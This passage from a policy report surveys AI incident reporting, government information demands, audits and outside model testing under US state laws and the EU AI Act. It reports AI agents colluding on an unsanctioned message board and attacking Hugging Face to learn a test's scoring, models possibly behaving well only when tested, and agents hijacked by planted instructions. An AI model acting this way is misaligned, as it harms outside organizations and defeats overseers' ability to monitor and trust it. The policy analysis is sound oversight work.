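For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines its safety argument. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. If OpenAI's research model had abilities close to those of a model it was already selling, the Hugging Face attack could have required OpenAI to send an updated report on the commercial model.

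### What happens to a report after filing

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer files. Members of the public can use the same system, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the July attack to the state, but the office may choose whether to review reports from the public. The law doesn't require the office to reply, investigate or warn anyone.

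The office or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has a similar rule.

The public can't obtain the reports through a records request in any of the three states. New York's exemption for internal-risk summaries cites section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the mistake, but a journalist could use it to challenge a refusal to release the summaries.

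The anonymized totals that California reports each year to the Legislature and the Governor may be hard to interpret. If the first report lists no critical safety incidents, developers may have had a safe year, or they may have had many alarming failures that did not meet the definition. The figures might include none of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's complaint against OpenAI.

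New York and Illinois can include other information relevant to frontier model safety in their yearly reports. They could usefully describe the kinds of events that companies asked about but did not have to report, without naming the companies.

California may eventually receive fewer reports. If a federal law or guideline sets equivalent incident-reporting standards, its Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow the federal standards instead, even if those don't require reports to California. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports.

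Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The office that will receive the reports is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and the RAISE Act allows it to send them to "other governmental entities", so Narayan argues that no new legislation is needed.

The proposal would help most of the other states, which have no right to receive these reports. It could help California too, because New York's deadline is up to 12 days shorter. New York may also share the summaries of internal risk, while the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not those summaries.

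Confidentiality is the main difficulty. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but it can't change the law of the state that receives them. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, so a copy received from New York might not qualify. States would probably need to settle this before New York sent them anything sensitive. Developers might also write more guarded reports if they expected officials in dozens of states to read them.

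## Government power to demand documents and answers

Under reporting duties, the developer first decides whether an event meets the law's definition of an incident. An authority that can demand information makes that decision itself. It can ask about events that no reporting rule clearly covers, such as the attempted exploit at RubyGems, and it can request logs and internal messages as well as the developer's summary of them.

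This power matters most when officials don't know in advance what to look for. Legislators who write a reporting duty have to describe the event beforehand, and in 2025 few of them would have thought of agents that contact one another during a test and break into another company. An official who can demand information can start with a broad question and narrow it. Suppose the official requests every alert from a developer's monitoring system over six months and finds that staff never looked into 40 of them. The official can then request everything about those 40.

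Officials get information through these powers only if they ask for it, and they usually do so after a press report, a complaint or an earlier disclosure. With a reporting duty, they can also learn things they had no reason to expect.

### How an EU request works

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation that the Act already makes it keep, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The additional information could include internal emails or test logs if the Commission can link them to one of the provider's duties.

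The procedure has up to three steps:

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but it doesn't have to.
2. The Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information it wants and sets a deadline. The request must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. The provider or its representative must supply the information. A lawyer can answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

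The Act sets no standard deadline. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let a provider ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

Older EU laws distinguish between a simple request for information and a formal decision requiring it. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to either, but can fine it for not answering only after a formal decision. By contrast, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, as well as for false answers.

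The Commission nevertheless seems to follow the older pattern. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

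The Commission can send requests before it opens formal proceedings. It normally has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine, but each request about that conduct restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years in total. If a provider broke a duty on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it three years later, the deadline for a fine would move from October 2031 to October 2034.

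The procedural rules also cover information that a provider shares in real time through a software interface. The Commission decides how this sharing works and how long it lasts. Officials might use it to follow a model's safety alerts as they happen, though the rules do not specify the kinds of data to be shared.

### Where the questions come from

The AI Office relies partly on outsiders to find out what to ask. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes online tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), to allege that the model's provider has broken its duties. These companies may notice problems early because they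 run the model every day and depend on the provider's documentation.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also ask the Commission to send a request. The panel must justify it, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. An expert who suspects a problem in a model can get evidence from the provider this way, but only if the Commission agrees to ask for it. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models and how well anyone can monitor newer ones.

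### Confidentiality and grounds for refusal

The answers stay confidential by default because the Act obliges the Commission to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains. More detailed rules apply once it opens formal proceedings. A company that does not identify its secrets when the Commission asks may lose protection for them. The Commission can also disclose information that a company claims is secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object.

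A provider under investigation can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings against it. Even then, its own staff get redacted versions of other companies' documents, while a few outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full text. Members of the public can request EU documents under a separate law, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

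Providers have few grounds for refusing to answer. A provider could argue that the Commission does not need the information to assess compliance, or that the Act does not cover the activity, as some lawyers have argued about models still in testing. In competition cases, the EU's courts have held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same protection would probably apply to AI providers. If the Commission fines a provider for not answering, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

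### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

Most of what is known about their contents comes from an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave Euractiv that week. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Blankvoort and colleagues had found the same gap in January.

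The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, and the Commission has not given a number. They covered three subjects:

- how the company protects its models, physically and against cyberattacks, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

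Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these questions to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. A company that had cooperated informally could therefore avoid a formal request. This is a sensible way for a small office to use its time, but outsiders can't tell whether a company that received no request had satisfied officials or was still talking to them.

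The Commission named no recipients in August. In October, Virkkunen told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It is unclear whether either American company was among the August recipients. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about attacks by the two companies' agents on other organizations to October. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that month that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

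In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since, according to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A complete answer to the first question might include failed attacks and near misses that neither company had to report, depending on how the Commission defined "incident". The question about monitoring concerns a general trend in the technology, which no incident report would describe.

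OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, and in early December a Commission spokesperson said that officials were assessing the replies. The replies are not public, and the Commission does not appear to have said how the other companies answered the copyright questions. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the Act exempts research activities.

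### General powers in the United States

American authorities have no equivalent of Article 91 and rely on their general powers, while private parties can obtain documents by suing.

| Power | What triggers it | What the company may have to provide | Whether answers become public | How the company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigative demand | An investigation of possible unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, written answers, testimony | Usually not, unless the FTC sues | Ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it, or refuse and make the FTC go to court |
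| FTC order for a special report | A decision by the FTC's commissioners, with no suspected violation needed | Written answers about its business and practices | The FTC can publish findings but not trade secrets | Ask the FTC to narrow it, or contest it in court |
| State attorney general's subpoena | A possible violation of state law | Documents and answers, often testimony | Usually not, until the state sues | Object, or ask a state court to limit it |
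| Congressional subpoena | A committee inquiry into a subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | The committee decides | Negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt proceedings |
| Discovery | A lawsuit | Material relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs, except privileged communications | Sometimes, through court filings or a trial | Object, ask the judge for a protective order, or settle |

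### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked the companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

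Consumer protection law limits what the FTC can ask. If a company told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment, the FTC can ask for the test records to find out whether that was true. The agency would find it harder to justify questions about a dangerous model that the company uses only internally and has never described to anyone, because no consumer has relied on a promise about the model or been harmed by it.

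In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about how it trained its models, assessed their risks before release and handled complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about real people. Disclosure laws now require some of the same information, but the public learned of the FTC's questions only because the *Washington Post* obtained the document. The leaked document showed what worried officials but not what OpenAI told them.

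Orders for special reports come closer to a disclosure rule. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC send the same questions to a group of companies without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and a year later its staff published their findings. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

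The FTC could use the same power to ask every large developer about losses of control, internal use of models or tests for dangerous abilities. It would get comparable answers and could publish the main findings. But it is not required to do so, and a study that takes a year is too slow to warn anyone of a danger.

A company that wants to resist an FTC demand usually negotiates with the agency's staff first. If that fails, it can file a formal petition, but the FTC publishes these petitions and its rulings on them, with confidential details removed. Objecting may therefore draw attention to an inquiry that was still secret. The FTC cannot enforce its own demands and has to ask a federal court for an order, which courts rarely refuse. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about special reports, the Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject,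 the request is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that even "official curiosity" could be enough.

### State attorneys general

Every state has an attorney general who can investigate unfair business practices, so an AI developer may face the same questions from several states at once. The conditions for issuing a subpoena vary by state, but an attorney general generally does not need proof of a violation before sending one.

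A subpoena may produce little, as California says happened when it subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An attorney general can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena or, with enough other evidence, sue. California sued, and its complaint made OpenAI's response public. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some redactions, such as protecting legal advice or details that would help hackers. The state can now seek the same documents through discovery, where a judge can examine those reasons and order the company to produce whatever they do not justify withholding.

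### Congress

A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could pass a law. Those subjects clearly include AI, so a developer would have trouble arguing that questions about its safety tests fall outside a committee's authority. The Supreme Court has also made it very hard to sue a committee to block a subpoena, so a company that objects generally has to refuse to comply and defend itself if Congress begins contempt proceedings.

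Committees often start with a letter, which has no legal force but may be followed by a subpoena. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor the output of AI models. The letters had little to do with dangerous AI abilities. Congress's questions depend on the majority's interests, which can change after an election.

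The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to surveys that Uuk cites. Their committee chairs can open inquiries from January 2027. Unlike an agency, a committee can question executives on television and publish the documents it obtains, including some that a company regards as trade secrets. The public might learn more from one determined committee than from years of confidential reports to a state office, but only on the subjects the committee picks.

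### Discovery in lawsuits

Discovery has already forced companies to reveal unpublished facts about AI training. A June 2025 ruling in a copyright suit by authors disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The summary required by California's training-data law might not have shown where the copies came from.

It can also reach information about how people use a model, one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found companies least open. In the copyright lawsuits brought by the *New York Times* and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order two months later.

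The publishers' lawyers can search those conversations for copied articles, but they cannot publish the conversations and have no reason to count how often the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Discovery is limited to what is relevant to the claims in a particular case, so it will produce evidence about a safety problem only if someone with the right to sue has been harmed by it. A company can also settle before the most damaging documents come out.

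### Whether demands can replace reporting duties

General powers to demand information can uncover facts that an AI-specific rule misses, because an official or a judge can adapt the questions to the case. They are worth keeping for that reason, but they are a weak substitute for a duty to report. The Commission and California both sent demands about the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI had made it public. If a company kept quiet about a loss of control that harmed nobody outside the company, officials would probably have no reason to ask.

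A company also cannot hand over records it never made. Article 91 works well partly because Articles 53 and 55 of the same law require providers to document their models and assess their risks, so the Commission knows that certain documents must exist. If no state or EU rule requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk, it could truthfully answer an FTC demand for such an assessment by saying it had none. The FTC could then ask what the developer's engineers had noticed, but it would have to reconstruct the risk from emails and testimony.

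Regulators need staff with technical skills to read the answers. Before the EU's enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office that receives thousands of pages from a well-funded company can easily miss the important page, and each follow-up question gives the company several more weeks to answer.

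Even an accurate answer is the company's own description of its work. Pour Demain and two other groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argue in an open letter to EU leaders (summarized by Uuk) that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently. Documents can show that a company ran a test and recorded a pass, but an outsider may have to rerun the test to find out whether the model should have passed.

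## Audits and outside testing of models

An outsider can check a developer's safety work in two ways. A compliance audit examines whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, while a model evaluation tests what the model can do.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to hold back any model that answers more than 60 percent correctly. A model scores 45 percent, and the company releases it. An auditor could confirm from the records that staff ran the test and followed the rule. A tester might find that the same model scores 80 percent with better prompts. The company would have kept its promise and still released a model that exceeds its own 60 percent limit. The tester, who saw only the model, could not tell whether the company had known about the higher score.

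### What an examiner can learn from each kind of access

An examiner with "black-box" access can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have.

Testers with such access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one working cyberattack is enough. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. If a model fails at a task in all 300 attempts, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent success rate would fail every time in only about 5 percent of such tests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A rate just below 1 percent could still mean many successes among millions of users, and the calculation applies only to the prompts the tester tried.

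Developers can make black-box tests more informative in several ways, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A company can provide a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, switch off the filters that block dangerous answers, or let the tester read the model's written reasoning. Without such help, a tester may not know whether a model that failed to answer lacked the ability or was refusing.

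"Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer to find the chance that the model will give it, even if the answer is too rare to appear in testing. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the model will produce it about once in a million attempts. Testers may also fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

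Full "white-box" access lets examiners inspect and alter a model's internal computations. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which researchers used such methods to find dangerous behavior that testing with prompts had missed.

An auditor with a company's test logs can rerun some of the tests and see whether the company published only the favorable results. Interviews and release checklists help show whether staff followed the rules. Transcripts of internal tests may help an outsider judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. The evaluator Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An examiner with the training data could check whether it included the test questions, or how much dangerous material had passed the company's filters.

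A company can still omit information from what it shows an auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
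| 2, moderate | Some model internals, test logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models, training data and safety-related communications, over several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
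| 4, very high | All of this plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, the group considered only the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. The top two still needed new technology, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's compute.

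Brief access is also less useful. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

### The Illinois audit

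From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies as large shortly before that date, or after it, has 90 days from qualifying to comply.

The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident. The auditor would still learn how the company plans to identify and respond to incidents, because the framework must describe this.

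Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The act does not expressly prohibit an audit firm from also advising the company, and it sets no limit on how many years the same firm can serve as auditor.

An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists from a smaller organization.

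The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. "Materials" most naturally means documents, so an auditor who wanted to test the model would have to argue that the audit required testing. The company may protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises and forbidding them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak but could make it hard for an auditor to compare thousands of pages of records.

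The final report must contain:

- whether the company substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

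Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too, so the public gets nearly the same document as officials. The act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably obtain them by subpoena during an investigation.

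A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. But a company could hire its first auditor late in 2028, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

Illinois can let developers comply with a future federal law instead of its own act, but only if that law requires comparable audits.

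### How California and New York lost their audits

California's legislators considered requiring audits before Illinois did. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act would also have required yearly audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bills. Under the final laws, a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

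One argument against a mandate is that if the law requires audits before there is agreement on how to do them, companies may pay for a checklist exercise that gives the public false confidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' association, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when they are appropriate.

Developers also have legal reasons to be wary of audits. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report may reveal gaps between a company's policies and its practice, and so could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. Exposing those gaps would also serve the public, which is a good reason to require audits.

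Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should not check "their own homework". They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which followed years in which regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work. They also point out that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because their competitors avoid the cost.

The lack of standards was a better reason to postpone audits than to drop them, and California's draft had already allowed more than four years before audits would begin. Illinois allowed about 18 months. Other fields already use outside audits. Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires them of very large online platforms.

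### The EU's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. The office can do this to check whether a provider is complying, if the documents and answers it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

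The Commission can require access to a model through the same kind of formal request it uses for information. Before it does, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under implementing rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, officials evaluating a model can request access to its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while they use it, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits, such as a very slow connection, that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

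The Commission may also order the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could learn which questions they ask and train its next model to answer them well.

Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When assessing their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep the information they see secure. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

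A provider that refuses access risks a fine, which makes Article 92 much stronger than any access right in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, a provider can launch a model without waiting for an evaluation, so officials would need to know about the model early and act quickly.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. It seems to have relied on requests for information, the earlier step under the Act.

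Even with full access, officials may still rely on the provider's own idea of safety. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) observes that providers decide what counts as "safe", which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices so that officials could compare providers without dictating what they choose.

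### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code have also agreed to bring in outside evaluators themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the evaluators must be independent, have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

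Under the Code, a company needs outside evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The second exception could matter while evaluators are scarce. A company that started looking two weeks before a launch might truthfully report that no suitable evaluator was available. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the company's efforts had been reasonable.

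The Code is also vague about how much access is "appropriate". The term can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, depending on the situation. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in abilities might require grey-box access or more. This is their interpretation, and the Commission could adopt a different one.

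In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organizations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The feedback was generally positive, though participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

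The office is also considering "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on it for January 2027. Open questions include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds the company could redact or delay their findings. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the companies.

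### Access by agreement

Most of the known results of outside testing come from voluntary arrangements. Brundage and colleagues report that the US government's CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested models before release and found safety problems, which developers then fixed.

In September 2025, OpenAI described results from outside testing of its models. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. To help the institute find these weaknesses, OpenAI had provided versions of its models without the usual refusals and let the testers read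 the reasoning of its internal safety monitor.

This is far more than query access, and it suggests that developers will share sensitive information when they expect to benefit. But the developers could have refused any of it. A developer can withhold a model from CAISI or the British institute, offer a weaker version, or allow too little time for testing. The public usually learns only what the parties agree to publish.

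CAISI can download open-weight models without asking the developer. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

The scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 provides for 30 days of early access to new models. That is about 21 business days, close to the minimum in the EU's Code, but developers can decline to take part. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has reportedly also obtained access to new models by agreement.

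METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents was unusual because it dealt with a real incident, the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

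Establishing these facts required records of what the agents had done, and prompting a finished model would not have been enough. As a nonprofit, METR had no legal power to demand such records, so OpenAI could have refused to cooperate. The Illinois audit might not have produced the same account, because the auditor's job is to check compliance rather than reconstruct an incident.

METR has also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level of assurance they define. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though competitors are not independent examiners.

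### Whether there are enough auditors

Qualified auditors are scarce. An auditor of a frontier developer may need to understand AI evaluation, cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance, and few organizations employ experts in all four. Many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

Few audits are required, however, because only a handful of companies meet Illinois's definition of a large frontier developer, and each needs one audit a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for particular tasks and take responsibility for the whole audit. They would also let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work, but would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Nineteen organizations attended the AI Office's workshop, which suggests that evaluators are available,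 though evaluating a model does not by itself qualify an organization to audit a company.

Cost is a weaker objection, because a $1 million audit would take about 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors missed or tolerated large frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues connect such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. In some other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that level because the industry has so few large developers.

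Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor that wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. A company can also look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public disclosure of each audit's terms, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want an oversight body that can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in American finance. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would adopt part of this idea by using licensed verifiers.

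Illinois already divides the cost of running its law among large developers. It could pay for audits the same way and have the state choose the auditor, which would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the company. The EU avoids part of this problem under Article 92, where the Commission selects the experts, but under the Code the company selects them.

### Missing standards

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore look at the same framework and disagree about whether the company had "substantially complied".

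A group of evaluators has published AEF-1, a standard on access, independence and disclosure for outside evaluations. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, issued guidance for third-party evaluators. Britain's AISI (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document. Both documents mainly address how to conduct an evaluation. An Illinois auditor would also need criteria for judging a company's internal controls. Established auditing practice can supply some of these.

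Standards can also become outdated or lead companies to focus on passing the test rather than on safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixed goals with methods that auditors can adapt. They also warn that a conclusion about a model may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A yearly audit suits subjects that change slowly, such as governance, but each new model needs its own evaluation.

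### Leaks

Giving examiners more access to a model increases what a leak could reveal. Even with grey-box access, someone can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it returns. A tester with an unrestricted version could misuse it for a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

Most of these risks have familiar remedies. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, work on the company's premises, and interfaces that let testers study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies considering a merger already use closed rooms and restricted teams to inspect each other's secrets. Newer methods would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the British institute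 have tried one such system, but only on small models outside commercial use.

A competent security audit might prevent more leaks than it causes, because developers are not perfectly secure either. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as a bank of questions about biological weapons that could be dangerous if it became public. The Commission can order limits on logging to keep the developer from seeing the questions, but an evaluator working by agreement has to negotiate for those limits.

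## Legal protection for employees who disclose risks

An AI developer's employees may already know about risks that it has not disclosed to auditors and evaluators, who would have to find them on their own. The *New York Times* reported that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in an October letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

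No disclosure law clearly required OpenAI to pass those warnings on. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so there was no critical safety incident to report, and a summary of a risk assessment can omit disagreements among staff. Officials with the power to demand the emails would have needed a reason to ask for them. Unless the executives chose to disclose the warnings, officials could have learned of them only from someone else inside the company.

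### Dangers that are not illegal

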